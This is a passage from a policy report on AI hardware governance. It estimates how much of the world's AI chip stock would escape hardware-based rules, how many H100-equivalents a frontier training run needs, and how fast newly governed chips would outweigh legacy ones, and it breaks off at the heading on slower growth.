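# The coverage problem in AI hardware governance: existing, smuggled, consumer and Chinese-made chips

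## What is the coverage problem, and which chips does it concern?

AI hardware governance is a set of proposals to oversee artificial intelligence through the chips that train and run it. Governments would require chip makers to build in functions that let a regulator or treaty partner check where a chip is, learn how much work it has done, or stop it from working without permission. Millions of AI chips already in use lack these functions, and more chips without them will keep reaching users by routes that no requirement covers. The coverage problem is the question of how much of the world's AI computing power these rules would miss, and whether that amount is enough to defeat their purpose.

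### AI chips and frontier training

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built to quickly do the arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. Leading examples, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by the research institute Epoch AI, are Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs (graphics processing units), Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium series. One such chip draws about 1,000 watts at full load, roughly as much as a microwave oven. Nvidia's H100, a Hopper chip released in 2022 at about $34,000, was the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, and researchers still use it as a yardstick.

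The computation used to train a model, or training compute, can be measured in FLOP, which are arithmetic operations on numbers with a fractional part. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. An H100 performs at most 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so one chip running constantly at that rate would need about 1,600 years to reach the threshold. A hundred thousand of them would need about six days, and in practice a good deal longer, because no training run keeps every chip at its rated speed. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives more than 100,000 H100s as a typical scale for frontier systems, meaning those at or near the limit of current capability. *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy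 (IAPS), cites an estimate that about 40 per cent of the growth in training compute came from using more chips, 33 per cent from longer training and 27 per cent from better chips.

These chips have to work together, each handling part of the model or part of the data. They must keep exchanging results, and slow links leave them idle. O'Gara and colleagues therefore treat high-bandwidth communication between chips as a key requirement for training the most advanced systems, and developers gather the chips in purpose-built data centres.

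AI chips attract regulators because they are physical objects, each in one place, that only a few companies can make, whereas anyone can copy data or an algorithm. TSMC, in Taiwan, fabricates nearly all leading-edge AI chips. O'Gara and colleagues cite a figure that high-end data-centre AI chips were less than 0.00025 per cent of all chips produced as of 2023, so a rule aimed at them could leave almost all other electronics unaffected.

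### What a hardware mechanism does

A hardware mechanism is a function in a chip, its firmware or its enclosure that reports, verifies or limits where or how someone uses the chip. (Firmware is the low-level software that starts and runs the chip.) The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) distinguishes these mechanisms, which change the hardware's design, from controls on its movement, such as export licences.

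A chip can support reporting by counting the operations it performs. The H100 already has counters that do this, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes how designers could adapt them to record the compute used in a training run.

Location verification, the standard example of verification, relies on timing. A server at a known location sends the chip a challenge, the chip returns a signed reply, and the server measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds of the challenge must come from a chip less than 1,500 kilometres away.

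The usual proposal for limiting chip use is an operating licence. Ansari describes a design by Petrie in which thousands of small security circuits spread across the chip each hold a usage allowance that shrinks with every authorised computation. The circuits check each licence and can shut off logic that the chip needs to run. Ten thousand of them would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100's area.

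A more ambitious proposal, usually called FlexHEG for short, would combine several such functions. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes an extra processor on the AI chip that produces verifiable claims about the chip's past and future behaviour.

Little of this technology is ready for use against an owner who wants to defeat it. Ansari sorted 20 mechanisms by technical readiness and found that those a treaty would need most are the least mature. Ansari also cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to 4 years, and that the new chips would take another 4 years to become widespread.

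In early December 2026, leaders in the US Congress agreed to attach the Chip Security Act to an annual defence bill that had not yet passed, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. The act would require location tracking or inventory monitoring on advanced AI chips sent abroad. The same week, Nvidia announced that it would make its "neocloud" customers outside the United States (younger companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) adopt Fleet Intelligence, software that can track where Nvidia's processors are.

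### Which chips fall outside

A rule enforced through hardware applies only to hardware with the necessary functions, whereas an ordinary law binds people and companies whatever machines they own. Some other tools, such as a cloud provider's billing records or a data centre's electricity meter, give information about any chip, old or new. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that existing hardware is enough to verify some international agreements, while others would need major investment in new verification infrastructure. The coverage problem is most severe for agreements and rules that depend on functions inside the chip.

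In this report, a governed chip has a working hardware mechanism and is subject to rules that use that mechanism. Ungoverned chips lack the working mechanism, the rules, or both, and they fall into five classes.

Legacy chips are those made before a governance requirement took effect. For example, an H100 that a cloud company bought in 2023 is a legacy chip, and it is probably still running. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, an essay on hardware mechanisms, points out that owners would have to replace or retrofit such chips, a task that grows as factories make more of them. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips by late 2025. Every chip sold while the mechanisms are in development will also be a legacy chip.

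The coverage problem also concerns smuggled and resold chips, whose current holder is not the one the seller or regulator has on record. In March 2026, the US Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of advanced AI chips to China (Asianet Newsable, *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*). Resale can be legal, though, as when a bankrupt data centre lawfully sells its chips to a buyer unknown to regulators.

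Consumer GPUs, sold for gaming or personal use, can also do AI work. O'Gara and colleagues note that some customers have bought them in large numbers and wired them together for AI training, in breach of Nvidia's terms of service. Lawmakers have tended not to regulate these chips. An earlier draft of the Chip Security Act expressly excluded consumer hardware, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

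A fourth class is chips from designers whom the rule does not bind. If Nvidia alone adopted a mechanism, it would not cover Amazon's Trainium2, even though Amazon is an American company. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimates that Amazon had probably deployed two to three million of these chips by the end of 2025.

The last class is chips made in states outside the regime, such as Huawei's Ascend 910C. US export controls cut Huawei's access to TSMC, and the company now has its chips made through a separate supply chain. A rule agreed only among the United States and its allies would give them no say over the design of these chips.

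One chip can belong to two classes. An H100 made in 2023 and smuggled into China the next year is both a legacy chip and a smuggled one, and a gaming card from 2022 is both a legacy chip and a consumer GPU. Adding up separate estimates for each class therefore counts some chips twice. The overlap also affects the remedy, because a regulator could ask the registered owner of a legacy chip in Texas to install new firmware but would have nobody to ask if the same chip had been smuggled.

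### Degrees of being ungoverned

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, found that chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia already had many of the features that governance would need. Recent data-centre chips commonly hold an identity key, a secret number fixed in the chip that lets it sign messages in a way no other chip can. They also commonly accept only firmware bearing the maker's digital signature. Together, these features could in principle let a maker add a crude location check or licence to a chip it had already built. CNAS suggested firmware updates of this kind for chips exported to places where the risk of diversion is high.

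Chipmakers generally did not design these security features to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. Ansari makes a similar criticism of the H100's counters, arguing that engineers built them for debugging, that firmware can access them, and that they offer the weakest defence against a hostile owner of any on-chip metering design. A single update might therefore be enough to govern an H100 in a cooperative company's data centre, but a smuggled H100 may be no easier to govern than a chip with no security features.

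Even a chip with a finished governance mechanism stays ungoverned if no rule uses that mechanism. The Chip Security Act applies to chips sent abroad. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates from customs data that 72 per cent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. A rule on exports alone would therefore leave most of the world's AI computing power uncovered.

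### Measuring what is covered

Coverage is the share of relevant computing capacity that is governed. It is a share of capacity because chips differ so much in power that a count of units misleads. The common unit is the H100-equivalent, or H100e, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines by comparing peak 8-bit operations per second:

H100e = number of chips × (peak 8-bit operations per second of one chip ÷ peak 8-bit operations per second of one H100)

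Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e. Amazon's Trainium2 is about two-thirds of an H100. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) counts Nvidia's GB200 as 2.53 H100e, and Huawei's older Ascend 910B is roughly a third, based on the comparison in Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. If 100 GB200s are governed and 100 Ascend 910Bs are not, half the chips are governed, but coverage measured in H100e is about 88 per cent.

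The unit's weakness is that it measures only how many operations a chip can perform per second, and ignores memory, networking and software. Nvidia's H200 counts as one H100e because it performs as many operations per second as the H100. But the H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory against the H100's 80, and moves data to and from it at 4.8 terabytes a second against 3.35, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*. This makes the H200 clearly better for tasks limited by memory, which include much of the work of running language models. Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* warns customers that memory bandwidth may hold back a chip with high peak figures, and that a model trained on one chip may run poorly on another until someone adapts it.

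The gap can be large across a whole stock of chips. Epoch AI built an index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips, and found that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, compared with 2.6 times for 8-bit operations. This error carries over into estimates of coverage. If ungoverned chips tend to have slower memory or poorer software than governed ones, a count in H100e overstates what their owners can do with them.

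The published totals also have gaps. Epoch AI counts dedicated AI chips from five designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei), and most of its estimates could be too high or too low by a factor of about 1.5. You and colleagues leave out AMD's gaming GPUs, which can do AI work though AMD did not design them for it. Consumer chips are therefore largely missing from the figures that most discussion of coverage relies on.

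Coverage also has to be kept apart from residual compute, the absolute amount of capacity that remains ungoverned. The two can move in opposite directions, as these invented figures show:

- Year one: 20 million H100e exist and 5 million are governed. Coverage is 25 per cent; residual compute is 15 million H100e.
- Year five: 100 million H100e exist and 80 million are governed. Coverage is 80 per cent; residual compute is 20 million H100e.

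Coverage has more than tripled, but a developer who wants to avoid the rules also has a third more ungoverned capacity available. Whether 20 million H100e would be enough depends on how large frontier training runs are by then and how much of that capacity a single developer could gather.

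## How much compute must be governed before frontier training is constrained?

The coverage a rule needs depends on its purpose. A government checking what one developer does in one data centre needs working mechanisms only on that site's chips. Colossus 1, the data centre xAI built in Memphis, holds about 300,000 H100e according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). That is 1.5 per cent of the roughly 20 million H100e sold worldwide by the end of 2025, so a rule meant only for Colossus 1 would need just 1.5 per cent coverage. A treaty to keep everyone in the world below a training limit would need nearly complete coverage, because it would fail if one sufficiently large cluster escaped it.

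### Targeted and comprehensive deployment

Aarne and Petrie, in their report on FlexHEG, distinguish between targeted and comprehensive deployment. Targeted deployment puts the mechanism only on AI chips that cause particular concern, such as those bound for a country where diversion is likely or those in the data centres that train the most powerful models. Comprehensive deployment puts it on all new data-centre AI chips, so that all buyers are subject to the same norms.

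Targeted deployment can achieve more than its low coverage suggests. A developer whose chips carried the FlexHEG unit could prove how much compute a training run used, which safety tests the model took and how it scored. If such chips were scarce, the developer could use them only to test the finished model, and Aarne and Petrie think this would still provide much of the same confidence. Outsiders could also rule out some undeclared runs. If a site accounts for nearly all the work its chips did, no large undeclared run took place there. If every model on public offer matches a declared run, none of them came from an undeclared one. Few companies would pay for a frontier model they could never release.

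A government might pay for a training run on ungoverned chips and keep the model for its own use. Aarne and Petrie accept that targeted verification gives no information about data centres whose chips lack the mechanism, and that governments could go on racing in secret. Chips that enforce rules do little to prevent this, because a developer willing to break the rules can move the work to chips that don't enforce them.

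Comprehensive deployment of governance mechanisms is meant to leave so few ungoverned chips that nobody could obtain enough for dangerous AI development. Chips that only report their use would leave a gap even with comprehensive deployment, because a state could let some "go missing", send them to a secret data centre and deny all knowledge. Chips that enforce rules would block forbidden work wherever they ended up. Neither approach affects chips made without these mechanisms, so the regime's success depends on how many of those chips a frontier training run would need.

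### The number of chips in a frontier run

A short formula gives the number:

chips needed = training FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second of one chip × utilisation × seconds of training)

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's rated speed that it achieves over the whole training run. Chips fall short of their rated speed because they wait for data, wait for each other and break down.

The largest training run with a published estimate is xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI puts at about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) already listed it as the largest in September 2025. An H100 performs about 10<sup>15</sup> 16-bit operations a second, so at 40 per cent utilisation it completes about 3.1 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations in 90 days. Completing a run of Grok 4's size in that time would need about 160,000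 H100s, or 0.8 per cent of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025.

This calculation counts the run in 16-bit operations and the stock in 8-bit ones. The percentage still holds because, as Epoch AI notes, a chip's speed usually doubles when the number of bits is halved, so a chip as fast as two H100s at 8 bits is generally as fast as two at 16 bits. Training entirely in 8-bit numbers would, however, reduce the number of chips a developer needs to about 80,000 H100s. Epoch AI understands that major laboratories now widely use 8-bit numbers for training.

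The 160,000 figure can be checked against Epoch AI's estimate that Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours, equivalent to about 114,000 chips running for 90 days. This agrees with the FLOP estimate only if each chip averaged about 56 per cent of its 16-bit peak, well above the 40 per cent assumed here. Both estimates rest on public statements by xAI that Epoch AI describes as often vague, so the true number of chips could easily be some way above or below 160,000.

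The number of chips needed is inversely proportional to the length of the training run. A 30-day run would take about 480,000 H100s, while a year-long run would take about 40,000. Commercial developers have reason to keep runs short, because better chips and methods arrive while a run is under way, and Epoch AI thinks the trend towards longer runs could end around 2027. A developer training in secret, with no product to launch, might accept a longer run.

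The size of the run makes a larger difference. Epoch AI has estimates for many earlier models, but labels its Claude Opus 4 estimate speculative. For newer models the public figures are informal, and neither of the two cited here comes from a developer. A comment on *My picture of the present in AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests about 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP for Anthropic's Claude Mythos, on the basis that 200,000 H100s doing 8-bit work for three months at 40 per cent utilisation would produce 1.3 × 10<sup>27</sup>. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, on the same forum, uses that figure for 2026 and projects 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> for 2028.

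| Training run | Estimated FLOP | H100s needed (16-bit, 90 days, 40% utilisation) | Share of 20 million H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 7,000 | 0.03% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 48,000 | 0.2% |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 160,000 | 0.8% |
| Largest of 2026 (informal) | 1.3 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 420,000 | 2.1% |
| Largest of 2028 (informal projection) | 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> | 6.4 million | 32% |

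A rule could therefore govern 99 per cent of the 20 million H100e and still leave 200,000 outside, more than enough to train another Grok 4. Coverage would have to exceed 99.2 per cent to leave too few for such a run.

That figure supposes that a single actor could get hold of every ungoverned chip in the world. Relaxing the assumption gives a more general condition:

coverage required = 1 − chips needed ÷ (total stock × share of ungoverned chips that one actor can gather)

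Coverage of 92 per cent would be enough to prevent a training run the size of Grok 4 if nobody could gather more than a tenth of the ungoverned chips, and 20 per cent would be enough if nobody could gather more than a hundredth. For a limit of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, which about 32,000 H100s could reach, the required coverage rises to 98 and 84 per cent respectively. Because the requirement depends so heavily on the share of ungoverned chips that someone could gather, a coverage target means little without a study of how hard it would be to gather them.

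### Turning leftover chips into a cluster

At the H100's release price, 160,000 of them would cost about $5.4 billion, which almost no one except states and very large companies could afford. Even for those buyers, money alone may not be enough to assemble that many chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025. That is enough for four runs the size of Grok 4, but the chips are spread across many buyers, none of whom necessarily has a frontier cluster.

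The chips would also need fast links, which for now means housing them at a single site, though methods for training across scattered chips could loosen this requirement. According to Epoch AI, a site with 160,000 H100e would have been the largest known AI data centre until February 2025, when Colossus 1 reached 200,000. The size of the largest known data centre has doubled about every seven months since Colossus 1 opened, so a cluster of 160,000 H100e is becoming less unusual.

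Power use is harder to disguise. In its calculation for Grok 4, Epoch AI allows 700 watts for each H100, roughly doubles that to cover the rest of the computing equipment, and adds a fifth for cooling and power conversion. On those figures, 160,000 H100s would draw about 270 megawatts at full load, as much as 200,000 American homes. Newer chips would draw less. Based on the server figures Epoch AI uses, about 64,000 Nvidia GB200s would supply the same capacity with about 160 megawatts, which is still the load of a large industrial site.

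Aarne and Petrie expect intelligence agencies to search for such places. The agencies might look for unexplained new buildings in satellite images, watch factories that someone could convert, investigate front companies, or notice when well-known AI researchers change their habits. Outsiders can already find much of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covers 86 sites that hold an estimated 44 per cent of it. The other 56 per cent is not necessarily hidden, but an inspector would have to account for it before concluding that no compute is hidden.

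*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, warns that states may refuse to let a rival's inspectors into military data centres and may stockpile chips before an expected ban. A state that never joined an agreement to govern compute would not need to hide its chips or data centres.

A secret developer would also need compute for more than the final training run. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* estimates that developing GPT-5, including experiments, probably took more total compute than developing GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5's final run was smaller. A developer with just enough chips for one run would have to copy methods that others had tested and accept the risk that the run would fail.

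These obstacles apply to someone who starts with scattered chips, but hardly to a large technology company whose existing data centres fall outside the rule, because it has already bought and connected its chips and arranged the power. Epoch AI estimates that Meta alone owned 2.3 million H100e at the end of 2025, enough for fourteen simultaneous runs the size of Grok 4. Regulators at least know who Meta is and can ask for its records. But a coverage calculation that treated those chips as spread among thousands of small owners would badly understate what one ungoverned company could do.

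### How much the frontier laboratories use

Governing the leading developers would probably cover less than half of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates for December 2025 of 1.74 million H100e for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta Superintelligence Labs and 0.62 million for SpaceXAI, as xAI is now called. These add up to about 6.1 million and cover research, training and inference (running finished models for users). The estimates are quite uncertain, particularly for DeepMind, where the 90 per cent range runs from 1.0 to 2.5 million, because Google does not publish how it divides its chips among DeepMind, cloud customers and its other products.

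The five laboratories' share should be measured against chips in operation. Epoch AI estimates that chips take one or two quarters to install after sale, which would mean that between 12 and 16 million of the 20 million H100e were running at the end of 2025. If 16 million were running, the five laboratories used about 38 per cent. Much of the rest probably went to smaller developers, companies that run freely downloadable models, recommendation systems for posts and advertisements, and AI for images, biology and robotics.

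A targeted rule covering every chip that the five laboratories used would leave out about 10 million operating H100e, enough for about sixty training runs the size of Grok 4. The laboratories' share may rise quickly. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in 2025 while the world's stock tripled, and Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20 per cent of the world's compute and both keep growing at OpenAI's rate while the stock keeps tripling, they will hold roughly 80 per cent within five years. This would simplify a regulator's work, since fewer companies would control more of the compute, but the amount of compute outside the rule would not necessarily shrink. If all five laboratories quadrupled their compute in a year while the operating total went from 16 to 48 million H100e, their share would rise from 38 to 51 per cent, and the amount outside would grow from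 10 million to more than 23 million.

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 from xAI, a competitor. A targeted rule would work better if it applied to a site and whoever used it, because a rule that applied only to chips a named company owns would miss most of the chips these two companies use.

### A moving frontier or a fixed danger level

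How much ungoverned compute a regime can tolerate is disputed, partly because of algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in method that let developers reach the same capability with less compute. Critics of compute governance argue that these improvements will eventually put any given capability within reach of small clusters.

Aarne and Petrie answer that better methods usually help large training runs too. Developers with more compute therefore stay ahead, and they can use their stronger models to build defences before weaker actors reach the same capability. For example, criminals could do less damage with a model that finds flaws in banking software if banks had used a better model to fix those flaws a year earlier. On this view, a governance regime need only cover the frontier as it moves and can tolerate small amounts of ungoverned compute.

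Barnett wants governments to keep the option of stopping development before anyone builds a catastrophically dangerous model, which for him includes a model that can speed up AI research towards something worse. Someone else having a stronger model does not help, because the aim is for nobody to have a dangerous one. For Barnett, the compute that governments cannot track must therefore be too little to train a dangerous model, however large the share they can track.

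The two views lead to opposite expectations about legacy chips. If all 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 worked together for 90 days at 40 per cent utilisation, they would complete about 6 × 10<sup>28</sup> operations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year. If that growth continued from Grok 4, a single frontier run would exceed this total around 2028, and someone with a small part of the stock would be far behind. In Barnett's view, the same chips become more dangerous with age, because methods improve each year and let their owners do more with them.

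Everything then depends on how fast the methods improve, and the estimates vary enormously. The *International AI Safety Report* cites a 2024 study that found efficiency improving two- to sixfold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines models' benchmark results with their training compute and release dates, and arrives at a central estimate of sixfold, with a range from no improvement at all to fiftyfold. When it considers only the models with the best algorithms of their time, the central estimate rises to ninefold and the range runs from 3 to 40. Barnett cites figures from 3 to 60. Applied to a capability that now needs 160,000 H100s for 90 days, these rates give very different futures:

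| Yearly fall in compute needed | H100s after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 80,000 | 40,000 | 20,000 |
| 6-fold | 27,000 | 4,500 | 740 |
| 9-fold | 18,000 | 2,000 | 220 |
| 60-fold | 2,700 | 45 | 1 |

The required coverage would rise accordingly. Suppose again that an actor can gather one in every hundred ungoverned chips, and that the total stock is 20 million H100e. Preventing that actor from matching Grok 4 requires 20 per cent coverage today. With sixfold annual progress, it would require 87 per cent after one year and 98 per cent after two, even if the world made no more chips.

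Small clusters may not benefit from algorithmic progress at the full rate, because *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the gains depend heavily on scale. An earlier study estimated a 22,000-fold improvement over a decade, or about 2.7-fold a year. For training runs of 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, the paper finds that the improvement could be only 20-fold, or about 1.35-fold a year, which is slower than hardware progress. It attributes 72 per cent of the gains it measured (on a logarithmic scale) to the switch from older networks called LSTMs to the transformers behind today's language models. Yearly rates are unreliable when progress comes in occasional jumps like this. But a run of 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP is about fifty billion times smaller than Grok 4's, and 10,000 H100s could complete 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 90 days, more than GPT-4 used. The finding is therefore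 reassuring about hobbyists but much less so about a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s.

Aarne and Petrie's position requires that more compute keeps producing better models. The record of individual training runs is mixed. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, reports that xAI's Grok 4 was not judged markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4 despite its record scale. One suspected reason is that it lacked improvements other laboratories had found. But those laboratories had spent heavily on experiments, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had more total compute than xAI at the end of 2025. A developer's advantage seems to correlate more closely with its total compute than with the size of its largest run.

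Aarne and Petrie's position also depends on the leaders turning their advantage into working defences in time. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the best freely downloadable models trail closed ones by six to seven months in cyber capabilities. That is a short time to repair the world's software. The leaders would also have to be both governed and careful, since a head start does not protect against an accident with the leading model. Aarne and Petrie propose that member states monitor and renegotiate the thresholds, and they concede that even small amounts of compute might prove to be a serious threat.

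Barnett has to assume that defences will not raise the level at which a model becomes catastrophic, or at least that governments should not rely on their doing so. He must also assume that efficiency gains would continue under a regime designed to stop them. That is less certain than the historical rates suggest, because laboratories use a lot of compute to discover better methods, so a limit on compute might slow discovery. Barnett does not rely on this slowdown. His proposed regime also restricts research, and he thinks some such restrictions would be needed for any restraint to last more than a few months. A fixed limit would also affect more developers every year unless it stopped them from training such models. On current trends, Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

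Both positions have most trouble with a dangerous model that already exists. Barnett notes that a model which took 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train can run on only a few, and that the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of the largest open models fit in about a terabyte. Aarne and Petrie propose that FlexHEG chips could keep weights from leaving a group of approved devices. If the weights leaked, a limit on training would not stop people from running the model, and even 99.9 per cent coverage of the 20 million H100e would leave 20,000 on which they could run it.

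## How large is the existing stock of AI chips, and how quickly will new chips outweigh it?

By the end of 2025, companies had bought AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s, and roughly two-thirds of that capacity was less than a year old. With growth this fast, chips governed by a new hardware rule could outweigh the older ones within a few years. But on recent trends, each year without the rule adds more ungoverned capacity than all earlier years combined.

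### The stock and its growth

Adding up Epoch AI's quarterly estimates, generated in January 2026, gives the totals up to 2024:

| End of year | Cumulative capacity sold (H100e) |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.3 million |
| 2023 | 1.6 million |
| 2024 | 6.9 million |
| 2025 | about 20 million |

The series begins in 2022 and includes AMD, Amazon and Huawei only from 2024, so the earliest totals are too low. Even a large correction to them would barely change the 2025 total.

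In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the capacity sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. This replaced its earlier estimate of 3.3-fold growth and a seven-month doubling time, which started in 2022 and so included 2023, when quarterly sales grew about sixfold in a year following the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between product generations. Nvidia had recently begun shipping its new Rubin chips but recorded no sales of them in the quarter that ended in July 2026.

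These figures describe new sales, but coverage depends on the whole stock. If sales grow at a steady rate, the stock grows at nearly the same rate. For example, if sales rose from 13 million H100e in 2025 to 33 million in 2026, the stock would reach about 53 million, 2.6 times its size a year earlier. If sales kept growing at that rate, the stock's annual growth would approach 2.5-fold. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which handles the production of Google's TPUs, shipped 2 million H100e of them in the third quarter of 2026, also about 2.5 times the figure for the same quarter of 2025.

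According to Epoch AI, the largest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70 per cent a year, and AI chips have historically become about 30 per cent more cost-effective each year. Together, these trends would increase the computing capacity sold by a factor of about 2.2 each year. Spending growth is less certain to continue than chip improvement, because spending was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 per cent of the world's economic output. If spending stopped rising, the capacity sold would grow only as fast as chips became more cost-effective.

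### How reliable the estimates are

Chip companies rarely publish how many chips they sell, so researchers estimate sales from revenue. For Nvidia, Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its sales figures starts with the revenue from AI computing products that the company reports each quarter, uses comments from earnings calls to divide this among chip models, and then divides each part by an estimated price. The resulting chip count depends heavily on that price. Nvidia reported $102 billion of this revenue for the financial year that ended in January 2025. If all of it had come from H100s, it would represent 4.1 million chips at $25,000 each but 3.2 million at $32,000.

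Epoch AI's estimate for Nvidia, which supplies over 60 per cent of the world's AI computing power, is close to the figures given by the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang. He put total shipments outside China up to October 2025 at 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million Blackwells. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.5 million, which is about 7 per cent lower in H100e.

The evidence for other designers is weaker. For Google, Epoch AI estimates how much the company pays Broadcom and divides that by a price per chip, which it estimates from production costs and Broadcom's profit margin. For Huawei, it relies on outside analysts. Epoch AI is least confident in its figures for Amazon, where large data centres set a firm minimum but the central estimate depends on indirect evidence.

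An older Epoch AI estimate, based on Nvidia's revenue and a dataset of AI clusters, put the stock of working Nvidia chips at about 4 million H100e at the end of 2024, after deducting chips that had probably failed. The newer quarterly estimates add up to 4.7 million without deducting failures, including 0.5 million of Blackwell capacity missing from the older data. The totals agree well, but both methods start from the same revenue reports and would share any error in them.

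### Who owns the chips

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI chip capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google alone owned the equivalent of about 5 million H100 chips, a quarter of the world total, with almost 4 million of that coming from its own TPUs. Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent, not counting smuggled chips or capacity they rent abroad.

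A regulator could therefore reach most of the stock by dealing with five well-known companies. But at the end of 2025 other owners held the remaining 29 per cent, or 5.8 million H100e, enough for 36 training runs the size of Grok 4 if someone could bring it together. Their share had fallen from 37 per cent in early 2024, but their capacity had grown from roughly 0.9 million H100e.

Outsiders also know least about this remainder. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its ownership figures relies on Nvidia's repeated statements that its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates to divide that half among the customers and compares the result with what Microsoft and Meta spend on equipment. It attributes TPUs to Google, Trainium chips to Amazon and all of Huawei's chips to Chinese owners. It has no comprehensive breakdown of the other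 owners, and many Nvidia chips reach their final buyers through server makers and distributors. These estimates cannot replace the records a government would need to register every large holding.

### How new chips dilute old ones

A simple model shows how quickly governed chips could come to dominate. Let S be the total stock on the day a requirement takes effect, g the factor by which the stock grows each year, and c the fraction of new capacity that is governed. After t years the stock is S × g<sup>t</sup>, of which S × (g<sup>t</sup> − 1) is new. A fraction c of the new part is governed, so:

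governed share = c × (1 − g<sup>−t</sup>)

The old chips stay ungoverned, along with the new ones that the requirement misses:

ungoverned capacity = S × [1 + (1 − c) × (g<sup>t</sup> − 1)]

The model assumes that growth is steady, that no chip is ever retired and that nobody adds a mechanism to an old chip. With 2.5-fold annual growth and every new chip governed, governed chips make up 60 per cent of the stock after one year, 84 per cent after two and 94 per cent after three. The first formula does not include the size of the original stock, so an error in the 20 million estimate would not change these percentages.

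Actual sales have reduced old chips' share of the stock just as fast. If every AI chip sold from the start of 2024 had been governed, coverage would have reached 92 per cent by the end of 2025. If governance had started a year later, coverage would have reached 66 per cent by the same date.

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's older Ampere generation, which includes the A100, fell from 87 per cent of the installed computing power of Nvidia chips at the end of 2022 to 21 per cent two years later. Its absolute capacity still rose slightly, because late purchases outweighed the estimated failures. At the end of 2024 it came to about 0.8 million H100e, five times what a training run the size of Grok 4's would need.

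A requirement is unlikely to reach every new chip. The next table supposes that it reaches 90 per cent of new capacity, starting from 20 million H100e and 2.5-fold growth:

| Years after start | Total stock (H100e) | Governed share | Ungoverned (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 million | 0% | 20 million |
| 1 | 50 million | 54% | 23 million |
| 2 | 125 million | 76% | 31 million |
| 3 | 313 million | 84% | 49 million |
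| 4 | 781 million | 88% | 96 million |

The governed share can never exceed 90 per cent, and ungoverned capacity more than doubles while the share climbs to 84 per cent. At first, nearly all the ungoverned capacity is in legacy chips, but after about 2.6 years most of it is in new chips that the requirement does not cover. If the requirement covered 99 per cent of new capacity, ungoverned capacity after three years would be 23 million H100e instead of 49 million. The amount of ungoverned capacity therefore depends heavily on which designers' chips the requirement covers.

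Those 49 million H100e could carry out about 300 training runs the size of Grok 4's at once, but only two or three of the largest runs by then if those kept growing fivefold a year.

### What slower growth changes

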